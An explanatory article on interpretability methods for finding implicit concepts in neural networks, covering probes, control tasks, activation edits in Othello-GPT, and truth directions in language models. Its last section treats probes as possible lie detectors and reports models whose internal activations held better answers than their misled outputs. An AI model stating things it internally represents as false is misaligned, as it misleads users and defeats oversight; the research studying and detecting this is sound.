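# How to identify implicit representations of abstract concepts in neural and hybrid AI systems

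## What it means for a learning system to represent a concept

An AI system represents a concept when some part of its internal state stands for that concept and can guide what the system does. In a program written by hand, that part usually has a name that anyone with access to the code can look up. A neural network instead learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs fit its training data, and whatever it has learned about birds, truth or chess is stored somewhere in those numbers without a label. Interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, includes methods for finding these concepts and checking that the network does represent them.

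### Symbolic, emergentist and hybrid systems

The usual way to sort AI systems by how they hold knowledge comes from surveys of cognitive architectures, which are programs meant to combine perception, memory, learning and action. Vernon, Metta and Sandini (2007), in *A Survey of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, compared a symbol-processing paradigm with a self-organising one on twelve points and treated hybrids as attempts to combine the two. According to Kotseruba, Avella Gonzalez and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research*, Duch, Oentaryo and Pasquier (2008) extended this threefold grouping in their survey *Cognitive Architectures* to cover the memory and learning typical of each kind. The 2016 review sorted 86 architectures into the three groups and found that hybrids were the most numerous.

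A symbolic system stores concepts as discrete named items and combines them by explicit rules, often if-then rules. One long-running example is Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge that the researcher Douglas Lenat worked on until his death. Lenat's team had taught it 25 million rules by 2023, according to Knees (2026) in *Linas Labor*, a newsletter column for the German newspaper Handelsblatt. One of them is that nobody can be in two places at once. According to Cycorp's *Frequently Asked Questions*, staff who typically hold doctorates in philosophy do much of this work by translating ordinary sentences into higher-order logic and then into CycL, Cyc's own language.

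In an emergentist system ("emergent" in the surveys), concepts arise from learning rather than being written in by a designer. The obvious current example is a large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, which learns by predicting the next word across a vast amount of text. Calling language models emergentist stretches the category used by Kotseruba and colleagues a little, because they left deep learning out of their review on the ground that it was then a set of practical techniques without a unified framework. Their description of emergent systems still fits language models, since knowledge is spread through the whole network and the system loses the transparency that separate symbols give.

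A hybrid system joins a learned network to a symbolic part. *Dual-process theories, cognitive architectures, and hybrid neural-symbolic models* connects such designs with the psychological theory that human thought has an explicit and an implicit side. CLARION, one of the architectures it reviews, stores facts as symbols and skills in a subsymbolic form. A clearer current example is a language model paired with a proof checker such as Lean. The model writes a candidate proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts or rejects it by fixed rules. The checker contains a definition of "prime number" that a mathematician can read, but whatever leads the model to try one step before another is not written down in this way.

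Vernon and colleagues wrote in 2007 that people can interpret symbolic representations because a designer usually wrote them, while emergent representations are "inaccessible to direct human interpretation". Nobody can read a concept off a list of numbers by eye, but indirect methods have progressed much further than a reader at the time would have expected.

### "Bird" in a knowledge base and in a network

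SUMO's *Bird* is an entry in an ontology, a formal catalogue of kinds of thing and the relations between them. The entry files birds under warm-blooded vertebrates, rules out anything being both a bird and a mammal, and adds a note in English about feathers. A separate rule gives every vertebrate a spinal column. A program that reads both can conclude that birds have spines, though nobody typed that in. Cycorp's *Rule*, a page of the company's glossary, has a line about birds that cannot fly:

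`(implies (isa ?BIRD FlightlessBird) (behaviorIncapable ?BIRD Flying-FlappingWings doneBy))`

In English, this entry means that a flightless bird cannot fly by flapping its wings. Both entries are explicit representations. A stored item names the concept, and a person can find, correct or delete that item and work out what will follow.

A neural network computes in stages, or layers. Each layer consists of units, and for a given input each unit produces a number, its activation. The activations of one layer, written in a row, form a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. A direction is a line through that space along which a concept may vary. Here is an invented layer with two units:

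| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| sparrow | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| trout | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| eel | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

Neither unit alone separates birds from fish, because the trout scores above the sparrow on unit 1 and the owl scores above the eel on unit 2. The direction (1, −1) does separate them. To measure how far a vector lies along a direction, one multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, which here means subtracting unit 2 from unit 1. The layer's representation of the difference between birds and fish is implicit, since later layers could use the difference although no single stored item is named for it. A vector can also lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a network that processes an image of the Matterhorn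 and scores high for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) looked for concepts such as "bird" in the word vectors of two models. One was Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google whose vectors have 2,048 entries. The other was word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. In Gemma they used the output vectors, one for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, which the model compares with its last layer's activations to score possible next words. They arranged the words using WordNet, a dictionary that files each word under a more general one, such as owls under birds, birds under animals, and animals under organisms. Then they computed the directions along which the vectors differ most. In a small tree of organisms,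 all the words had much the same value along the first direction. The second direction separated animals from plants, and the third and fourth together contained a direction that separated birds from fish.

Gemma's vocabulary lists words, so it has a vector, or row of numbers, for the word "bird" but none for what an owl and a sparrow have in common. That information lies only in the positions of the vectors for "owl" and "sparrow" relative to the others.

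Nava and Wyart attribute this pattern to the tendency of words that are close together in WordNet to appear near each other in text. On the curve they fitted to the organism tree, the excess of co-occurrence over chance falls with the number of steps *d* between two words as 1.967 × e^(−1.235*d*). The curve gives about 0.57 for "bird" and "animal" (one step apart), 0.17 for "bird" and "fish" (two steps), and 0.01 for "bird" and "flower" (four steps). They also proved that in an idealised, symmetrical tree, any positive co-occurrence measure that decreases with distance yields word2vec vectors whose main directions split the tree from coarse to fine. The arrangement in Gemma therefore doesn't require a special mechanism for handling kinds and sub-kinds. Because word2vec shows the same arrangement without carrying out any reasoning, finding a bird direction in a language model is weak evidence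 about how the model uses the concept.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a neural network encodes each concept as a direction in its activation space. The activation vector for an input is then roughly the sum of the vectors for the concepts present in it.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes this as *h* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ, where *h* is the activation vector and each *c* is the vector of one concept. For the word "Paris", *How to track your tangent space* (2026) suggests that the sum includes France, capital cities and art, but is unlikely to include baseball. If the concept vectors were at exact right angles, each concept could vary without affecting the others. But a language model probably has far more concepts than dimensions, so the angles can only be close to right angles. The proposal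 that networks store concepts this way is called superposition.

The idea is older than the current models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if moving in one direction changed the gender. The name caught on much later, with five papers using it by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). Many of those papers use the hypothesis to justify using linear tools without testing it.

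The linear representation hypothesis is also imprecise. The claim that all concepts in a network are directions already has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weaker claim that some concepts are directions can't be refuted by counterexamples, because it doesn't specify which concepts it covers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the phrase covers a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they count as the same.

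Lee and colleagues propose making each claim about one concept, in one model, at one layer, on one set of data. Such a claim is true if there are weights *W* and a constant *b* for which *Wh* + *b* predicts the concept with an average error below a stated tolerance. This test determines whether the information has formed in the layer, but other evidence is needed to show whether the model uses it to produce its output. Being this specific is tedious but correct, because a good deal of confusion in this field comes from treating a result about one layer or one word list as a result about the whole model.

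### What makes a concept abstract, and four tests for one

Here, a concept is abstract to the extent that it covers cases with no surface form in common. Huben and colleagues found a direction in Pythia-70M, a small language model, for words that begin with "w". That concept is not abstract, because its cases all share a letter and a one-line text search could find them. "Bird" is modestly abstract, since "owl", "penguin" and the French "moineau" (sparrow) share no spelling that marks them as birds. Truth is much more abstract, since a true sentence can be about anything.

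A claim that a network holds such a concept has to get through four tests.

The first is whether the concept is decodable, meaning that it can be read from the activations. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes the procedure with a translation model. Researchers feed the model sentences in English and French, record the activations of its first hidden layer, and train a probe, a much smaller model, to predict the language from them. The probe's predictions are random at first, and training adjusts it after each one according to the error. If the error settles at a low value, the layer carries information about the language. Researchers keep probes small and mostly linear because a powerful probe might learn to extract something that the network itself never could. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence than its success, because the information may be there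 in a form that the probe cannot read.

A probe's results must also be compared with suitable controls, because a probe with enough capacity can memorise its examples. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks (2019) check for this by training the probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those equally well, its success with the real labels is no evidence about the network. A probe can also detect a correlate instead of the concept itself. For example, a probe trained only on sentences about birds and fish may be distinguishing air from water, which a few sentences about bats and diving penguins would reveal. Claims about geometry also need controls. Park and colleagues reported that the directions of unrelated concepts are at right angles, as their theory predicted. According to Lee and colleagues, Golechha and Nandi then observed that random concepts are also nearly perpendicular in such high-dimensional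 spaces.

The third test is intervention, which means changing the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. In the simplest method, a researcher adds a vector that shifts the activations from one concept towards another. The prediction should be specific. According to Nava and Wyart's account of the theory of Park and colleagues, a shift from "bird" towards "fish" should change which animal the model writes about without changing the probability that it writes about an animal. Yetman makes the same point with grammar. If some activations encode parts of speech, disabling them should make the model worse at parts of speech. If the model confuses dogs with horses instead, that interpretation is refuted. A null result is harder to interpret because two mechanisms may each be enough to produce the behaviour, in which case removing one changes nothing even though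 the model was using it.

Last, the result should hold across wordings, languages or domains, and many results fail this test. GloVe word vectors scored 75 per cent on one set of analogies such as king to queen, but below 30 per cent on a larger set that Gladkova and colleagues built. Merullo and colleagues found that a language model tends to encode a relation linearly when the two items often appear together in its training text, as a country and its capital do, but not when they rarely do, as with a company and its chief executive. Sometimes studies share only a label, as when "gender" means the step from "king" to "queen" in one study and assumptions about nurses in another. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) learns maps from a concept to its parent, such as from owl to bird, but fits a separate map for each domain and each depth of the hierarchy,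 so its success leaves open whether the network has one general representation of "is a kind of".

### Representation or look-up

The meaning of "representation" is disputed. Machine learning researchers use the word for almost anything that happens between a network's input and its output, and in that sense it is trivial to claim that networks have representations. Under Yetman's stricter definition, a system represents a feature if some internal state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables behaviour that stays reliable when conditions change a little, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Researchers can get evidence on the first two conditions by decoding with good controls, on reliability by varying wording and domain, and on the causal condition by intervening on the state.

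The rival view is that a language model has memorised an enormous table of inputs and outputs and looks up its answers there, with some randomness. Bender and Koller (2020) held that a language model would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response to cope with unfamiliar inputs. Behaviour cannot strictly rule out a table, since any finite set of answers could come from one. How plausible a table is depends on how the model handles new cases, because a table has no answer for inputs it doesn't contain. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

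Patel and Pavlick (2022) devised such a case with colours. They gave a language model sixty examples that paired a colour's numerical code with its name, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the researchers shuffled the pairs at random. They then rotated the whole colour space, which made every pairing wrong but kept the distances between colours the same, and the model scored 36 per cent. These scores are low, but 36 per cent would be very hard to reach by recalling a stored list of codes and names, because the rotated pairs were unlikely to be in anything the model had read.

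One reply, which Yetman takes from the writer Ted Chiang, is that a language model is a lossy compression of the web, like a blurred photograph, and only appears to generalise. Yetman answers that, according to theories of representation, minds do much the same thing when they compress experience into something useful for prediction. This seems right as far as it goes, but it does not show that any particular answer came from a representation, and Yetman accepts that models sometimes just look things up. Good performance cannot settle the question either, so one has to examine how the system works inside. A driver who collects the children from school by an unfamiliar route may have a map in mind, may have tried every road, or may know that taking every second right turn happens to work in that town.

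People who want to state a system's goals or limits in human concepts need to know what it means for the system to represent a concept. An engineer can attach a prohibition to the item "Bird" in a knowledge base, and the rule will apply to whatever the program files under it. A neural network that runs a wind farm and must stop the blades when birds come near has no such item. If the network has only memorised situations from its training footage, the limit may fail in the first new situation. If it has a concept of birds, that concept may match the human one on the footage but differ from it for bats, drones or a flock in fog. Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) listed several open problems of this sort. One is ontology identification, which means working out which of a system's own concepts a goal in human terms should apply to. Another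 is training concepts conservative enough to exclude very atypical cases, for which adding counterexamples to the training data had proved insufficient. A third is predicting how a learned version of a human concept will carry over to radically new surroundings, which requires first finding the concept in the network.

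## The Othello board inside a network trained on move lists

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network only on lists of Othello moves, then searched its activations for a representation of the board. The experiment became a standard test case because a short program can compute the true state of every square after every move, so researchers always know what a correct probe should output.

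The game starts with four discs in the centre, and black moves first. A new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. An entry such as "D6" in a move list gives only the square where the player put a disc, though the move may have changed the discs on several others. The state of a square is abstract in the sense used here because no single move records it and very different lists can lead to it.

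### Training on move lists

Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Each of its eight layers produces a vector of 512 activations for every move. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each square outside the centre. These words started out as random vectors, so the network had no initial information about which squares are neighbours. Unlike AlphaZero, the game-playing program in a later case, Othello-GPT had neither the board nor the rules built in.

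One version of the network was trained to predict the next move in 20 million games in which a program had picked legal moves at random. A second version was trained on about 140,000 championship games. On games held back from training, the first version's top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

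Li and colleagues also checked whether the network had memorised games. They trained another copy on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate on unfamiliar games was only 0.02 per cent.

### Training a probe and checking what it learned

To train a probe for one square, Li and colleagues ran the network on many partial games and recorded one layer's activation vector *x* after the last move. An ordinary Othello program supplied the label: black, white or empty. Four fifths of these pairs served for training and the rest for testing. The linear probe computes

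*p* = softmax(*Wx*)

where *W* is a grid of 3 × 512 weights that turns the vector into three scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts *W* and leaves the network alone.

Their non-linear probe is a small network with one hidden layer between the activations and the three scores, so it can detect combinations of conditions that no weighted sum can. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across all layers.

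| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |

A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. Probes on the untrained network have a lower error rate because even random weights preserve some information about the moves.

A powerful probe could have reached the 1.7 per cent error rate by working out the board itself instead of reading it from the activations. The list of moves fully determines the board, so even if the activations held only a scrambled copy of that list, such a probe could learn the rules of Othello from enough examples.

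Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried their control tasks on ELMo, an older language model. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The non-linear probe scored 97.3 per cent on the real tags and 92.8 per cent on the random ones, while the linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent respectively.

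Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the non-linear probe and 26.0 for the linear one, so the non-linear probe's extra tenth of a point on the real task came with a much greater capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. The concept may still be present when selectivity is low, but one cannot tell what the probe relied on, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

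Control tasks also have a weakness. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag. The best strategy for the control is therefore pure memorisation, which is a poor match for the real task. Researchers still use the method, as Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) did in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, where they used selectivity to track when twelve concepts become decodable as a language model trains.

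For Othello, the untrained network is the more relevant control because the concern is that the probe itself computes the board from the moves. On the untrained network, the non-linear probe did barely better than the linear one, so it cannot extract the board from just any mixture of moves. However, training might have arranged information about the moves so that the probe could finish a computation that the network never finishes, and ruling that out requires an intervention.

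### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded from the linear probes' poor accuracy that the network's representation of the board was essentially non-linear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by colour. With these labels, a linear probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time in the best layer, compared with 75.0 per cent for black and white. On an untrained network, a linear probe never got above 37 per cent.

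An invented example shows why the labels matter so much. Suppose that a layer has a direction for the square E6 on which "mine" scores +1 and "yours" scores −1:

| Player to move | Disc on E6 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| black | black | +1 |
| black | white | −1 |
| white | black | −1 |
| white | white | +1 |

Black discs and white discs each score +1 on some moves and −1 on others, so the score alone gives no information about a disc's colour. Giving a linear probe a second number for whose turn it is (+1 for black, −1 for white) doesn't help, because the disc is black when the two numbers match, and no weighted sum can separate matching pairs from the rest. A non-linear probe can, which explains why it succeeded with the original labels.

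The same reasoning roughly predicts the accuracy of the first linear probes. On average over a game, about 53 per cent of squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76 per cent of the time, and the real ones scored 75 to 80 per cent.

In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the natural terms for this task because the rules are the same for both players, so the network can find the legal moves without representing which player is black. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier moves, used only the current player's moves or only the opponent's.

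The researchers described the board correctly, but the network represented it in different terms. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a network that computes gravity, with a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. The representation will look non-linear to a researcher looking for distance, but linear to one looking for squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. So when a non-linear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, it is worth trying different labels before concluding that the network represents the concept non-linearly.

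### Flipping a square in the activations

A network can carry information that it never uses, a problem that returns with truth and falsehood in language models. To find out whether Othello-GPT uses its board, Li and colleagues changed one square in the activations and checked the predicted moves:

1. Run the network on a partial game and choose a square to flip, say E6 from white to black. Use an ordinary Othello program to list the legal moves on the altered board.
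2. Adjust the activation vector until the probe reads E6 as black. Each small step is *x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*, where *L* measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board and *α* sets the size of the step. The probe's weights stay fixed.
3. Run the next layer and repeat the adjustment there, and so on up to the last layer. Later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still fit the old board and partly undo a single edit.
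4. If the altered board has *N* legal moves, take the network's top *N* predictions. Count the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

After the edit, the network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 test cases, compared with 2.68 when its unedited predictions were scored against the altered board. In a second set of 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The second set is the more convincing test because the network can't have memorised which moves follow impossible boards.

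Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations in each layer, *x*′ = *x* + *αw*. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10. Removing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02 errors.

These results largely answer the worry that a powerful probe might work out the board by itself. If it had, we would not expect pushing the activations along its directions to produce exactly the legal moves of the altered board. Li and colleagues also altered each square in turn to see which ones mattered for a given move. The probability of the network's predicted move depended mostly on the squares that made it legal. In the network trained on championship games, it also depended on many other squares, as one would expect because those players were trying to win.

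### One board or many local rules

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the network has a board. The network may instead have many local rules, each tied to a few squares, and the probes may only read off their combined results. A programmer, by contrast, would write one rule for trapping discs and apply it everywhere.

Some parts of the network do look like local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron in an early layer. If a disc has just been played at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule does not depend on whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong and need correcting elsewhere in the network.

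Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation using at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. The team then switched off the neurons that responded to one particular pattern of discs that makes a square legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.76 per cent when a different pattern made the same square legal. The network therefore does use these rules, but in most cases other parts of it maintained the prediction.

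Some of the evidence from Nanda and colleagues supports this. From about the middle of the game, the network often got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. Simpler cues may be enough to find the legal moves when few squares are empty. But editing the network's internal board still worked in these late positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, so the network was still using it.

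The best evidence for a common board comes from *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), which trained single networks on two games at once. In one pairing, the second game removed trapped discs instead of flipping them. Directions from probes trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board of this variant almost as well as the variant's own directions. Another pairing kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The two sets of directions initially looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). A single rotation of the whole space in each layer raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions, which shows that the network had learned the same arrangement for both games.

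Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found shared structure within one game. A linear probe of the whole board has 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Their probe, which combines one vector per square with one vector per state, was still 99 per cent accurate, and edits based on it left almost no errors. This is weaker evidence for a unified board than it may seem, because the version they used for editing gave each square a vector of 52 numbers, not many fewer than the 64 squares it had to distinguish.

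The two pictures are compatible. The decision trees of Singh and colleagues take the states of squares as inputs, and the trees worked about as well when those inputs were read from the network's activations along the probe directions. A rule such as "if C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" needs something that records who owns D1. Singh and colleagues suggest that the early layers build a board spread over many neurons, and that layers 5 and 6 contain most of the rules for finding legal moves. They also cite *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) for circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move, which do not fit the local rules Singh and colleagues describe. On this evidence, the network has a board in a consistent format, but it fills in and reads that board partly with rules of thumb rather than one general rule.

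### Whether the network has learned the game

A network can represent the board without having fully learned the game, and much depends on its training data. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) found two problems in the network trained on championship games. The network can accept a move after one opening and reject the same move after another opening that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones also made most of its games invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

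The basic finding has held up in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven learn the layout of the board and represent it with very similar features.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by examining how a network learns a new task. They gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a small sample of these labels, and recorded the labels it predicted for new move lists. They repeated this many times with fresh labels and computed two scores. One measures how often two lists that lead to the same board get the same prediction, and the other measures how often lists that lead to different boards get different predictions. A network that uses the board to learn new tasks should score near 1 on both.

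A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 and 0.624, while one with no Othello training scored 0.708 and 0.843. Prior training did not help the transformer on the first score, though it helped four other types of network, and it made all five types worse on the second. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers trained Mamba, one of the other types, to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but recovered "enough of" the board to give the right set of legal moves.

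This can be reconciled with the probe results. The 99.6 per cent accuracy is for single squares, and if errors were independent, all 64 would be right only about 77 per cent of the time. The two kinds of test also measure different things. Editing the activations shows what Othello-GPT uses to predict legal moves, whereas Vafa and colleagues measured what a network relies on when it learns something new. Finding a concept with a probe therefore doesn't show that the network will build on it in further training, even if it uses the concept to predict moves.

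Cao and colleagues measured the total probability that the version trained on random games gives to illegal moves over a whole game. This total stayed low, though it rose to 7.1 per cent by move 58. Li and colleagues reported a much smaller error rate, but they counted only the network's top choice. Linear probes could also tell legal moves from illegal ones and separate three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and making a move that only the opponent could make. Cao and colleagues did not try pushing the activations towards a violation, so their result shows that this information can be decoded but not that the network uses it.

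## Truth and falsehood in language models

An ordinary program can correctly label every square of an Othello board, but no program can determine whether every sentence is true, so researchers who look for truth in a language model have to start from statements whose truth they already know. They then test whether their findings carry over to other statements. This work could be useful because models sometimes produce false statements that people cannot easily check. A probe might catch some of these false statements if the model's activations separate them from true ones.

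### A direction from two averages

The simplest way to compute a concept's direction takes only labelled examples and a subtraction. A researcher feeds the model true and false statements, records one layer's activation vector for each, and computes

*θ* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻

where *μ*⁺ is the average vector of the true statements and *μ*⁻ that of the false ones. To classify a new statement, the researcher subtracts the overall average from its vector and measures how far the result lies along *θ*. A positive number means "true".

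Suppose a layer with two units gives (4, 1) for "Paris is in France", (6, 3) for "Oslo is in Norway", (0, 1) for "Paris is in Japan" and (2, 3) for "Oslo is in Peru". The averages are (5, 2) for the true statements and (1, 2) for the false ones, so their difference, *θ*, is (4, 0). The second unit responds to the city, but its effect cancels out because each city appears once in each group, which would not happen in unbalanced data. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used this method on statements about cities. They sampled the wrong countries at the same rates as the right ones, so that an ending such as "China" did not indicate whether a statement was true.

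The usual alternative is logistic regression, which adjusts a direction until it separates the two groups as well as possible. If another concept's direction overlaps with the truth direction, the fitted direction shifts away from the overlap because this reduces errors. It can then classify well but be a poor estimate of the direction along which the model represents truth.

Kim and colleagues introduced a forerunner of both methods, concept activation vectors, in computer vision in 2018. As Räz (2023) explains in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, the user collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and random images that do not, then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets' activations in one layer. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to that boundary. The user can then measure how strongly the concept is associated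 with a predicted class, such as "zebra". Kim and colleagues found that colours and shapes were easy to detect in early layers, while more complex concepts, such as gender, were easier to detect in later ones.

### Searching for truth without labels

A probe trained on labelled examples is hardest to trust on questions that nobody can label, which are where people most want help. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) therefore introduced contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for truth without labelling statements as true or false. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

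They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". These texts differ in their wording as well as in their truth, so the researchers subtracted the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and did the same for "No". They then trained a linear probe to give the two texts probabilities of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, by minimising the average of

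[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is near 0. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything scores 0 on the first term and 0.25 on the second, while a probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 scores a total of only 0.01. The total is the same whichever text gets the 0.9, so the method sorts texts into two groups without revealing which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so even a useless probe would score at least 50 per cent.

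The method averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for logistic regression with labels. Burns and colleagues also trained a probe only on questions about whether Amazon reviews were positive. It averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy on other tasks.

They also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8. The activations therefore still contained better answers than the output did. The unusual prompt may have caused the drop, rather than UnifiedQA imitating the wrong answers, because the researchers noticed that starting with correctly answered questions had much the same effect.

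The method did much worse on plain statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) applied it to Meta's LLaMA 30B, using sentences such as "The earth orbits the sun" and their negations. Accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 per cent. In the last layer, the probe gave sentences without "not" an average probability of 0.968 and sentences with "not" an average of 0.035. It had learned to detect negation, which satisfies both terms of the formula as well as truth does. Subtracting the averages was meant to prevent this, but this probe had a hidden layer, so it could use differences that remain once the averages match. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and the next most prominent need not be truth.

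### Truth directions and the word "not"

Probes trained with labels also failed on negated statements. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained non-linear probes on statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, and found that they worked on a topic left out of the training. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B. With scientific facts as the new topic, the probe on the last layer was right 82.6 per cent of the time. When they inserted "not" into such statements, this fell to 40.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it to only 52.6 per cent.

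Marks and Tegmark looked more closely at the geometry, using three sizes of LLaMA-2 and simple statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers. To find where in the network to look, they ran the model on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and on the same sentence with "Chicago", then copied single activation vectors from the first run into the second. Copying the vectors at the end of the sentence made the model more likely to label the false statement "TRUE", so they took their activations from the full stop. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified statements about Spanish words with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Because the two sets of statements have almost no words in common, this accuracy is good evidence that the probes detect something more general than a topic.

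In the 13-billion-parameter model, the truth direction for statements about cities and the one for their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model first represents something like "close association". Paris and France are closely associated in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false.

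Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, put this into a formula. They recorded activations from layer 12 of LLaMA-3 8B for about 45,000 statements and approximated each vector as

*a* ≈ *μ* + *τ* *t*_G + *τp* *t*_P

Here *μ* is the average for the set of statements, *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector *t*_G is a general truth direction, and *t*_P is one that reverses under negation. The researchers chose the two vectors that minimize the squared error of the approximation.

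This explains why the earlier probes failed. True and false affirmative statements differ by 2(*t*_G + *t*_P), while true and false negated ones differ by 2(*t*_G − *t*_P). A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the first direction, and how it does on negated ones depends on

(*t*_G + *t*_P) · (*t*_G − *t*_P) = |*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²

If *t*_G is longer, the probe works on both affirmative and negated statements. If the two are equally long, it performs at chance on negated statements, and if *t*_P is longer, it tends to classify true negated statements as false and false ones as true. The formula also gives the three stages in LLaMA-2 if *t*_G grows relative to *t*_P from layer to layer. It fits the idea of close association too, because *τp* is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". A logic program has no comparable problem, since its rule for "not" reverses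 the truth value of any sentence.

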